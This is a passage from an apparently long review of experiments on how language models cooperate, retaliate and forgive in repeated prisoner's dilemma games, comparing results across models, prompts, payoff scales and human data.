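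Fontana and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Romero and Rosokha of how people construct strategies for the repeated dilemma, which observed that people favour simple rules such as always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. They compare this with their own finding that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 play like grim trigger when conditions are bad for cooperation and like always cooperate when they are good. But bad conditions for the students meant a low reward or a short game, while for the models they meant an opponent that defected often, with the payoffs and the length of the game held fixed. Knowing that a student always defects in a two-round game with low rewards tells us little about how that student would play against a frequent defector in a long one.

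### Leniency when partners make mistakes

A better comparison would look at what people do right after a defection. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, measured this with 384 participants at Harvard. Their games had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round, and in most sessions the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's, so any defection by their partner might have been an accident.

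*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* defines leniency as not retaliating after a first defection, and forgiveness as returning to cooperation after retaliating. In the games where cooperation could be sustained, participants cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds right after their partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Many participants explained that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. They were slower to make peace once they had retaliated, and with one error in eight moves they returned to cooperation in 18% to 33% of cases. FORRT's database of replications lists one successful replication of the study.

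Llama 2's behaviour seems less strange given these results. A partner who always means to cooperate but errs in one move out of eight makes moves that look exactly like those of a random program that cooperates with probability α = 0.875. Most people forgive such a partner's first defection. Fontana and colleagues' models faced random opponents of this kind, whose occasional defections may have looked like mistakes.

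People in these games could also be exploited. Tit-for-two-tats, one of the strategies Fudenberg and colleagues identified most often, defects only after two defections in a row. A player that alternates between cooperating and defecting therefore never triggers retaliation. With the usual payoffs and no errors, the alternator earns 4 points a round and the lenient player earns 1.5, the same as if the lenient player always cooperated. In the researchers' simulations, which included errors, the alternator did better against tit-for-two-tats than tit-for-two-tats did against itself, whatever the reward for cooperation. A random opponent with α = 0.7 would also gain, averaging 3.3 points, because tit-for-two-tats cooperates with it in 91% of rounds, above the break-even rate of 82%.

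Many people, then, also forgive too much by the definition used for language models. They seem to suffer little for it because few others take advantage. The researchers looked for alternators among their participants and found no significant number. But the laboratory games against extortionate programs showed that cleverer opponents can still exploit people.

Two differences still favour the view that the models went further than people. The first is that the Harvard participants knew moves could go wrong, while Llama 2's prompt included nothing about errors. The human figure for the matching condition is 13% to 42%. A model whose play resembles "always cooperate" must cooperate after nearly every defection, which is well above that range, although Fontana and colleagues did not separately report the rate after a first defection.

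People also limited their leniency more often. Besides tit-for-two-tats, many participants used versions of grim trigger that wait for two or three bad rounds in a row and then defect permanently. Against a random opponent with α = 0.7, two defections in a row come up after about 14 rounds on average and three in a row after about 51, so a player using one of these rules would usually have started defecting permanently before the end of a 100-round game. Unconditional cooperation was rare in the games with errors, at 6% of participants or fewer. It was more common in the researchers' error-free control sessions, at an estimated 24%, but that estimate is less reliable because two people who always cooperate with each other never show how they would respond to a defection.

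### Putting models in a human experiment

Random programs and human partners are different opponents, so the comparison remains unsettled. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tried to make the comparison closer by giving models the same game that people had played. They took the human data from a 2022 experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, in which people played 100 rounds either with one fixed partner or with changing partners. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0. As in the human experiment, the two choices were called blue and yellow, and the prompt didn't mention a prisoner's dilemma.

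People cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and in 28.5% with changing partners. This is how reciprocators should behave, since a player who will not meet the same partner again cannot reward or punish that partner. Most of the models cooperated at similar rates in both conditions, or cooperated more with changing partners. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round under both conditions. Gemma 7B cooperated in 93% of rounds with a fixed partner and 88% with changing ones, and Falcon 7B stayed above 87% in both. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more with changing partners, as did Phi Mini MoE, which cooperated in 28% of rounds with a fixed partner and 50% with changing ones.

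With changing partners, all five models cooperated more than people did, several by more than 50 percentage points. With a fixed partner, the gap was smaller, and Phi cooperated only half as often as people did. All five models are small by current standards, so a frontier model might behave quite differently. Four have 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the Llama models that Fontana and colleagues tested.

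The prompt also told each model that "you are a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies". The results therefore show how these models play when imitating a person, and they may play differently without this instruction. If anything, the instruction should have brought them closer to the human rate, but most were still not close to it.

The larger problem for the view is that a model can cooperate often without being forgiving. The models played other model agents, and a player whose partner never defects has nothing to forgive. Qwen cooperated in all 100 rounds and finished with 300 points. A cooperator gets 3 points in a round if its partner cooperates and none if its partner defects, so Qwen's partner must have cooperated every time. We therefore can't infer from Qwen's record what it would do after a defection. Gao and Raffo did not measure cooperation after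 a defection, but they suggest doing so next, along with repeating each condition in independent runs.

Constant cooperation also earns high scores when partners are friendly. When partners changed, all five models scored between 233 and 300 points, above the human average of 157. With a fixed partner, every model except Phi, the least cooperative, beat the human average of 212. But the models would still be vulnerable to a partner who set out to exploit them. This game's payoffs allow more tolerance than the usual ones, because they raise the generosity bound from 1/3 to 2/3, but a player that always cooperates exceeds the higher bound too.

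An older result shows a similar gap where forgiveness plays no part. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Brookins and DeBacker in which GPT-3.5, prompted to pretend to be human, played a single round of the dilemma. It cooperated 65.4% of the time, against 37% in a pooled analysis of human experiments, though about 28% of its replies contained no clear choice. A single round has no earlier defection to forgive, so the experiment measures willingness to cooperate with strangers. That willingness might well carry over into forgiveness, but Llama 2's near-total defection against hostile opponents shows that it doesn't have to.

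Experiments with defecting partners give mixed results. Jung and colleagues attribute the persistent cooperation of small instruction-tuned models to passive compliance. But in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models facing strategies that defected often moved towards defection, much as Llama 2 did with a short memory.

The broadest comparison with people gives the least support to a general claim that models forgive too much. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models in several kinds of game and compared their cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with a human range of 20% to 50%. None of the models fell within that range, but a simple learning program, which does more of whatever has worked before, cooperated 42% of the time. The range is narrow, since only two of the six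 versions of the game in Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment produced human cooperation between 20% and 50%. Still, some models cooperated far more than people, as this view would predict, while the others did not cooperate at all.

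## The view that they retaliate or defect first

On the opposing view, language models forgive too little, either punishing a single defection for the rest of the game or defecting unprovoked. Llama 3 played much like this in the experiments by Fontana and colleagues, and more evidence comes from GPT-4 and later models.

### GPT-4 and a partner who defected once

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play ten rounds with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the remaining nine.

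Akata and colleagues tested three OpenAI models in their 2023 preprint. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 covered GPT-4, the older OpenAI models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. The prompt labelled the two actions J and F and included the points for each combination, the results of all earlier rounds and the length of the game, which was ten rounds. Each model answered with a single letter, at a temperature of 0. A player scored 10 points for defecting on a cooperator, 8 for mutual cooperation, 5 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The models played one another and three programs, one that always cooperated, one that always defected and one that defected only in the first round.

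The table shows how many of the ten rounds each model defected in. The last column gives the points the always-defecting program earned. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation would have earned it 80.

| Model | Against always cooperate | Against one defection | Against always defect | Points for always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 55 |
| Claude 2 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 60 |
| text-davinci-003 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 80 |
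| text-davinci-002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

GPT-4 retaliated but never defected first. It cooperated in every round with both Llama 2 and the program that always cooperated. Claude 2 did defect first, against a partner that always cooperated. It defected in nine rounds and finished with 98 points to the partner's 8.

The same experiment supports the opposing view only for some models, because Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 never retaliated. Both cooperated all ten times with a program that defected every time. This may not have been forgiveness, though. Akata and colleagues excluded the smaller versions of Llama 2 because they chose whichever option was listed first more than 95% of the time. If the 70B version had some of the same habit, it may have cooperated without taking its partner's moves into account.

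GPT-4 gained from refusing to forgive the program that defected once. It scored 90 points, whereas cooperating throughout would have earned it 72. The program cooperated from the second round on regardless of what GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 risked no retaliation by defecting. But their combined score was 100 points, and it would have been 154 if GPT-4 had kept cooperating. A partner who had defected by mistake and then tried to restore cooperation would have done as badly as the program.

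GPT-4 was also much stricter than it needed to be. With these payoffs, the generosity bound is 60%, so GPT-4 could have forgiven more than half of its partner's defections without making them profitable. People are also more lenient than GPT-4, since some of Fudenberg and colleagues' participants did not retaliate after a first defection, even in games without errors.

GPT-4 was slightly more forgiving in its game against Claude 2, where it defected in seven rounds and scored 43 points. With seven defections, that score requires one round of mutual cooperation, seven of mutual defection and two in which GPT-4 cooperated while Claude 2 defected. A grim-trigger player can have only one round of that last kind, so GPT-4 must have cooperated at least once after Claude 2 had defected.

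The known ending doesn't seem to explain GPT-4's behaviour. Backward induction leads to defection throughout, but GPT-4 cooperated with the always-cooperating program even in the tenth round, when defecting would have earned it 2 more points at no risk. An uncertain ending didn't make it more forgiving either. According to Pal and colleagues' summary of Akata and colleagues' supplementary results, GPT-4 defected in every round when the prompt gave even a small probability that the game would end after each round. GPT-4 still retaliated after most changes of wording, although it resumed cooperating when told that its partner could make mistakes.

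### The strategies of five later models

In the main experiment by Pal and colleagues, the prompt said only that the interaction would last several rounds, not when it would end. The table gives the share of cooperative answers out of 50 for each situation, with the model's own move first in each pair.

| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
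| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | Win-stay lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 | Between Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | Generous tit-for-tat |

The CD column supports the opposing view. Four of the five models never cooperated right after a partner exploited them, in a combined 200 answers, while Llama 3.3 sometimes did.

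The models differ in how long they punish. GPT-4o never returns to cooperation, which matches what Akata and colleagues found for GPT-4. Claude Sonnet 4 defects once and then cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime. GPT-5 also returns to cooperation after mutual defection, but if the partner cooperated while GPT-5 was punishing it, GPT-5 resumes cooperating only about half the time.

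Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only one of the five models that sometimes defects first. It opened with a defection in 9 of 50 answers, and after defecting on a cooperator it cooperated in only 1 of 50. At these rates, it would exploit an unconditional cooperator from the start in 18% of games, and in those games it would keep defecting for about 50 rounds on average before cooperating. Pal and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Payne and Alloui-Cros, who had models play whole games and found that Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defection.

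In actual play, all five of Pal and colleagues' models cooperated in every round of all 15 games when the researchers told them that the game would last at least ten rounds. These games do not test forgiveness because there were no defections to forgive.

### What exploiters would earn from these strategies

Against a partner who always defects, a model only ever sees CD and DD. If it cooperates in a share c of all rounds of a very long game, then c must satisfy

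c = c × p(CD) + (1 − c) × p(DD),

where p(CD) and p(DD) are the probabilities of cooperating after those two outcomes. This gives c = p(DD)/(1 − p(CD) + p(DD)), and the defector averages 1 + 4c points.

For Claude Sonnet 4, c is 1/2, so always defecting earns 3 points a round, as already worked out for Forgiver. For Llama 3.3, c is 0.56/(1 − 0.26 + 0.56), or about 0.43, so always defecting earns about 2.72 points a round.

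An alternator does slightly better against Llama 3.3. Llama almost always cooperates after the alternator has cooperated, so the alternator averages about 4.94 points when it defects. When the alternator cooperates in the next round, Llama cooperates only about 26% of the time, so the alternator averages about 0.79. Its average over the two rounds is 2.87, still less than 3. Against Claude Sonnet 4, an alternator averages only 2.5.

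So neither exploiter earns more than a partner who simply cooperates. More generally, Pal and colleagues calculate that in an infinitely long game all five strategies are Nash equilibria, which here means that no opponent can earn more against a strategy than that strategy earns against a copy of itself. Each of the five earns 3 points a round against its copy, so no pattern of defection can average more than 3 against any of them. By the definition used here, none of the five is excessively forgiving under these conditions.

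Forgiver only just passes this test. A constant defector gets its 5 points before its 1, so if the game ends after each round with probability w, the defector averages

(6 − w)/(2 − w)

points per expected round, which is more than 3 for any w above 0. The gain is tiny in long games, 3.01 points at w = 0.01, but it grows to 3.67 at w = 0.5. Forgiver is therefore an equilibrium only if the future counts for as much as the present. Pal and colleagues told the models the value of w in a separate experiment, and Claude Sonnet 4 kept playing Forgiver at every value up to 0.5. GPT-5 cooperated less after mutual defection when w was 0.5, as a cautious player should.

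How well constant defection does against Forgiver also depends on the payoffs. A constant defector averages (T + P)/2 points a round, which equals R with the usual payoffs. Pal and colleagues also tested games in which T was 10 + x, R was 10, P was x and S was 0, so a player gave up x points by cooperating. In these games a constant defector averages 5 + x points a round against Forgiver, which is more than the 10 points for mutual cooperation when x is above 5. Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver for every x below 10.

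At x = 8, the models' answers imply that a constant defector would average about 13 points a round against Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3, about 10.8 against GPT-5, and only about 8 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. When cooperating means giving up this much, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 forgive too much even though they never cooperate right after CD. The defector gains because both models return to cooperation after a single round of mutual defection.

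### How a second round of history changes the result

Llama 3.3's result is less certain than the averages suggest. A periodic defector's profit depends mostly on how often the model cooperates after CD. Llama 3.3 does so 26% of the time, which is below the generosity bound of 1/3. But that rate is based on 50 answers, and Pal and colleagues' interval for the true rate runs from 16% to 40%, which includes the bound.

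They also ran a version whose prompt described the last two rounds. The next table compares the long-run averages that follow from each set of answers.

| Model | Always defect, one round shown | Always defect, two rounds shown | Alternator, one round shown | Alternator, two rounds shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.00 | 2.33 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.18 | 1.00 | 1.55 | 0.50 |
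| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 3.00 | 2.33 | 2.34 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.72 | 3.67 | 2.87 | 3.71 |

With more history, Claude Sonnet 4 becomes firmer against a constant defector. It defects twice for each time it cooperates, so the defector gets 5, 1 and 1 over three rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro stops cooperating with a constant defector altogether.

With two rounds of history, Llama 3.3 becomes more forgiving. When a partner defected after a round of mutual cooperation, Llama cooperated again in 38 of 50 answers. It retaliated consistently only after being exploited twice in a row, when it always defected, and then it cooperated again. A constant defector therefore gets payoffs of 5, 5 and 1 in a repeating cycle, and a partner who defects every fourth round would average 3.32. Both strategies earn more than mutual cooperation, so Llama 3.3 shows excess forgiveness in this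 setting. Pal and colleagues also describe it as excessively cooperative here.

This is the clearest exception to the opposing view among the five models. It also shows that a model's strategy after one round can poorly predict what it would do with a longer record. Claude and Llama changed in opposite directions when the researchers added a single round.

Severe retaliation can also hurt the agent that retaliates. Pal and colleagues ran 15 tournaments among the five models' strategies, with different payoffs and game lengths. Claude Sonnet 4's strategy, usually Forgiver, won 12, while GPT-4o, whose strategies were mostly grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift, won none. However, none of the entrants was designed to exploit the others, so a strategy gained more from readiness to restore cooperation than from protection against a deliberate defector.

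### Newer models in one-shot games and with changing partners

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models nearly always defected in single-round games, whether or not they reasoned at length first. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, on four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a public-goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which players gain by undercutting each other's prices. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

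The prompt told each model to maximize its own points, which probably encouraged defection. Pal and colleagues found that a similar sentence made three of their five models defect almost constantly, even in a repeated game. But when they ran a one-shot version without that sentence, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still never cooperated in 50 answers each. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in 8, and Llama 3.3 in all 50.

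Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 cooperated in all 50 answers about the first round when the prompt mentioned several rounds, so their defection in the one-shot game does not show that they defect first in repeated games. Their choices depended on whether they expected to meet the partner again, as a reciprocator's would. Llama 3.3, by contrast, cooperated whether or not the game was repeated.

Tewolde and colleagues also studied repeated games, with an 80% chance of another round after each one and a record of the last three rounds. They rescaled each game's payoffs so that 0 meant universal defection and 1 meant universal cooperation. The table gives the averages across models and games.

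| Setting | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 |
| Repeated with the same co-players | 0.59 |
| Changing co-players, with their recent record | 0.32 |
| Changing co-players, with a fuller record that includes their earlier partners | 0.23 |

Playing repeatedly with the same co-players recovered more than half of the possible gain from cooperation. Much of that benefit disappeared when co-players changed every round, even though the models could see how each new co-player had behaved towards others. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a co-player who had defected in the previous round, a forgiveness rate of at most 20%.

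The models' distrust went beyond retaliation, since they cooperated less with a co-player who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record yet. A reciprocator would cooperate more with the first, or at least treat the two alike. Tewolde and colleagues found that uncertainty about the other players' intentions appeared in 58% of the models' stated reasons in these games, so the low cooperation may reflect caution as much as punishment.

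With fixed partners, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also often opened with a defection in the traveler's dilemma and the public-goods game, where reasoning models tend to free-ride. All the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, the game most of the other studies use, so the averages in the table understate how well they cooperated in it.

Cooperation still succeeded in the long run despite the retaliation. In a further calculation, Tewolde and colleagues let models that scored well become more common in the population. With repeated play, the average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99. In single rounds, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because the more cooperative models died out.

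### Whether this carries over to steady defection

Someone who thinks models forgive too much could reply that these experiments don't test the case in dispute, which is a partner who mostly cooperates but keeps defecting now and then. Akata and colleagues used a single betrayal and announced which round would be last. Pal and colleagues asked about one or two rounds at a time. Tewolde and colleagues had the models play one another and included no partner that defected on a schedule.

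The objection about single betrayals is weak for GPT-4, because a partner gains nothing from later defections if the model stops cooperating for good after the first. The same holds for GPT-4o if it plays as it answered. The known ending is also a poor explanation, since GPT-4 didn't take advantage of it and Pal and colleagues' models had no ending to reason from.

The objection is stronger for models that punish and then return to cooperation. If Claude Sonnet 4 plays Forgiver throughout, a partner who defects every k rounds averages 3 − 1/k, so defecting at regular intervals never earns more than cooperating. That calculation assumes the model reacts to the twentieth defection as it did to the first. But a model's response can change over a long game, as when Llama 2 turned against a constant defector and later went back to cooperating with it. These studies include no comparable test of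 Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5.

Behavior also varies by model, but not in a consistent direction. Llama 3 resembled grim trigger, while its successor Llama 3.3 was the most forgiving of the five models Pal and colleagues tested. GPT-3.5 tolerated occasional defections, GPT-4 and GPT-4o tolerated hardly any, and GPT-5 punished defection but usually resumed cooperating. Results for the same model can also differ between studies. GPT-4o cooperated in about half of Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot dilemmas but in none of Pal and colleagues' 50 trials.

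*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) likewise reports that cooperation varies across providers and generations. Its 13 programmed opponents are a much broader set than that of Akata and colleagues. They include constant defectors, random players, several versions of tit-for-tat and a program that punishes each new defection for longer than the last, but no periodic defectors.

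## The view that results reflect the set-up, not a disposition

On a third view, how much a model forgives depends on the prompt, the memory format, the language, the size of the payoffs and the model version, so these experiments do not show a disposition, and no general claim about language models is justified.

This view combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a single model behaves differently when experimenters change details that should not matter. The second is that different models behave differently under the same conditions, which could be true even if each model were consistent.

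### One persona in three layouts

In May 2026, Ye, Cao and colleagues argued in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that researchers should check whether their conclusions survive small changes to the set-up. The same four researchers published a fuller analysis that October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. Both papers use the same repeated game, models and prompts, so they amount to a single line of evidence.

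GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 played ten-round games with the usual payoffs, 30 times per condition. Each model faced four fixed opponents (tit-for-tat, a random player, always cooperate and always defect) and a copy of itself.

Ye and colleagues gave each model the persona of a strategic participant who maximizes long-term points, looks for exploitable patterns in the opponent's play and adjusts to gain an advantage. They wrote this persona as a prose paragraph, as a bullet list and as a small table. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the prose version and in 23.0% with the bullet list.

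The table shows how much cooperation changed, in percentage points, when the researchers replaced the prose version. The figures for fixed opponents are the average size of the change across all four. When the opponent was a copy, cooperation always fell.

| Model | Bullet list, fixed opponents | Bullet list, copy | Table, fixed opponents | Table, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
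| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

An experimenter who tested GPT-5.2 only with the prose persona would conclude that it never takes advantage of a cooperative partner, while one who used only the table would conclude that it always does. Against a program that always cooperates, a player who cooperates in a share c of rounds averages 5 − 2c points a round. In the May paper, Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points a round against this program with the table than with the prose, the largest difference possible. It must therefore have cooperated in every round with the prose and defected in every round with the table.

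The three versions differ slightly in wording as well as layout. The bullet list ends with a separate instruction to stay strategic and competitive, which the prose mentions only in passing. But the table also has this instruction, and copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated almost as much with the table as with the prose, so the extra emphasis can't be the whole explanation.

Another sentence in the prompt may explain why the table mattered so much more against fixed opponents. The prompt described such an opponent as one that "follows a fixed external policy", and a copy as another model with the same prompt. A model that takes a fixed policy to mean a fixed schedule has good reason to defect every time.

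Playing a copy can also magnify a small change. Suppose a grim-trigger player opens with cooperation half the time. It cooperates in 50% of rounds with a program that always cooperates. When it plays a copy, both sides open with cooperation in only a quarter of games. In the other games, both players defect from the second round on, so cooperation over ten rounds is about 28%. With the bullet list, GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap, cooperating 73% of the time with the always-cooperating program and 23% with a copy.

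The grim-trigger player in this example has changed only its opening move and still responds to defection as before. A fall in cooperation between copies therefore doesn't show that a model has become less forgiving. The large shifts in cooperation between copies count more directly against claims about how cooperative a model is than against claims about how it treats a defector.

### Instructions and memory format

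Ye and colleagues also varied the description of the game. A moral version, in which players either cooperate fairly or exploit each other, raised cooperation between copies of GPT-5.2 by 19.3 points compared with the standard version. Gemini's cooperation fell by 9 points, although the drop could be due to chance. A version that stressed risk raised Claude's cooperation by 3.3 points and lowered DeepSeek's by 6.7.

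The rise of 19.3 points means that GPT-5.2 cooperated at most 80.7% of the time with the standard description, but it cooperated 98.2% of the time in the persona experiment, which used the same prose persona and action names. The difference may be due to the standard description's instruction to maximize total points, which the basic prompt lacked. A similar instruction lowered cooperation in three of Pal and colleagues' models.

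The format of the history mattered least. The researchers presented earlier rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without running totals, and the largest statistically reliable change was 6.2 points, for GPT-5.2. They didn't vary the amount of history, so this result doesn't contradict the large effect Fontana and colleagues found when they showed Llama 2 more past rounds.

Some of these changes count more than others against a claim about disposition. Ye and colleagues treat the layout of the persona and the history as details that should make no difference, but they treat the description of the game as a genuine condition, because people also respond to how a game is described. If a model cooperates more when the prompt calls defection "exploitation", that may be part of its disposition, but a response to bullet points is much harder to explain that way.

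### Payoff scale and language

Changing the size of the payoffs is a cleaner test. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should not change how a model plays, because no move becomes better or worse relative to another. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models play the same way after such a change.

In their game, the players are suspects under interrogation who want to keep their penalties low. Each gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 10. The generosity bound is 2/3 whatever the scale of the penalties, because it depends only on ratios of payoff differences.

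Han and colleagues multiplied these penalties by ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000. Five models played copies of themselves for ten rounds, with prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic. Each player was also told either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Each model played 200 games at each scale, making 10,000 games across the five models.

In the table, the persona effect is the cooperation rate of players told they were cooperative minus the rate of players told they were selfish, in percentage points.

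| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest cooperation at any scale | Persona effect, factors up to 0.1 | Persona effect, factors from 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Cooperation changed with the scale in all five models by more than chance would explain. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary sizes. The models didn't all change in the same way, so averaging them hides most of the effect. Average cooperation varies by 15 points across the scales, while Grok's varies by 64.

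The persona results are stranger, because at the two smallest scales, where no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told that they were selfish. The effect reversed at larger scales for Claude and Gemini, but not for Qwen and Grok.

A 91-point effect in the wrong direction suggests that Qwen misread something. Han and colleagues checked that their program scored the moves correctly, but note that this doesn't show the models understood the dilemma. The story may have contributed, since a "cooperative" suspect could also be one who helps the police. The data do not settle whether this guess is right.

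Language changed both the level of cooperation and its sensitivity to scale. Within each model, the range across scales differed between languages by a factor of about two, and four of the five models were most sensitive to scale in English. Comparisons between languages are less reliable, however, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then told the model to maximize a reward. This flaw doesn't explain the effect of scale within a language, since the wording stayed the same at every scale.

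Han and colleagues also compared each player's ten moves with four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. As the penalties grew, GPT-5.4 Nano moved from always defect towards always cooperate, while Gemini moved away from always cooperate. But most games matched none of the rules exactly, and about 95% of the tit-for-tat labels were best guesses. So a claim that a model plays like tit-for-tat may rest on a loose resemblance at one payoff scale.

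### Differences between model generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, from April 2026, kept the prompt style constant and varied the model. It tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games, ten of them about cooperation. The prompt named the two actions with neutral letters, in random order, and stated the number of rounds, usually ten.

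Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In OpenAI's Mini line it fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% with GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% with GPT-5 Mini, but in Google's Flash line it rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% with Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% with Gemini 3. The study's figure of a 33-fold decline for OpenAI compares a Mini model with a smaller Nano model. The decline is eightfold within the Mini line and tenfold within the Nano line.

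Comparisons between large and small models are less reliable because the two groups faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly smaller models played one another and themselves, whereas nine frontier models played only fixed strategies, with a single trial for each combination of game and opponent. The larger Claude models cooperated about 30 points more often than the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, but part of that gap may come from the difference in opponents. The Mini and Flash trends don't have this problem, because all of those models were in the first group.

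Models with fairly similar overall rates can also behave very differently at the end of a game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and in more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds.

The study also reports how often models cooperated after each kind of move by the other player, pooled over the cooperation games.

| Model | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected |
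|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

All the forgiveness rates in the last column are below 1/3, the bound for the usual payoffs. But that bound applies only to a player who rewards cooperation, which Llama 3.3 seldom does. With the usual payoffs and these rates, a partner who always defects would average about 1.9 points a round against Llama 3.3, compared with only 0.4 for one who always cooperates. A partner would still score more by defecting even if Llama 3.3 never forgave.

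Llama 3.3 behaved very differently in the experiment by Pal and colleagues, where it almost always returned cooperation. Their prompt didn't reveal when the game would end and described only one past round, while the April study announced the ending, showed the whole history and pooled ten games. Any of these differences might be responsible. At least for Llama 3.3, the set-up seems to determine whether the model reciprocates at all.

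### Whether any ordering of models survives

Rankings of models by cooperation rate are unstable. In the study by Han and colleagues, Grok had the lowest cooperation rate at one scale and the highest at another. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, however, stayed well above Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen at every scale and never fell below GPT-5.4 Nano.

Results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show the limits of this stability. It cooperated about 40% of the time both in the April study and across the payoff scales, although the prompts were very different. But the results of Ye and colleagues imply that two copies of it cooperated at least 77.7% of the time with the prose persona and at most 22.3% with the bullet list.

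The ranking of companies isn't stable either. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* puts the larger Claude models (69% to 72%) above Gemini 3 Pro (56%), but among the smaller models it puts Gemini 3 Flash (57%) above the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 (about 40%).

Forgiveness seems to vary less across set-ups than cooperation does. GPT-4 retaliated under most wordings, and most of the later models tested by Pal, Tewolde and their colleagues usually retaliated too. Most of the rates in the April study are below 5%. These experiments used different prompts, payoffs and opponents, so a single artefact can't easily explain why their results agree. Llama 3.3 was the most forgiving model in the table above and among the five tested by Pal and colleagues.

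The set-up can still affect forgiveness. In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, Llama 3.3 went from below the generosity bound to well above it when shown two past rounds instead of one. The persona's layout can matter too. Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 cooperated least when the persona was laid out as a table, against all four fixed opponents, including the one that always defected. Some of that difference may come from the opening round, when there was nothing yet to forgive. Han and colleagues varied payoff scale and language only in games between copies, so their results do not show how either affects the way a model treats an opponent that always defects.

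The evidence thus supports the third view's objection to general claims about language models, but it does not show that individual models have no disposition. GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini differed under one prompt, but each could still be consistent. Sensitivity to the set-up also varies by model. No change to persona, description or history moved cooperation between copies of DeepSeek V3.2 by more than 8.8 points.

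### Comprehension checks and longer games

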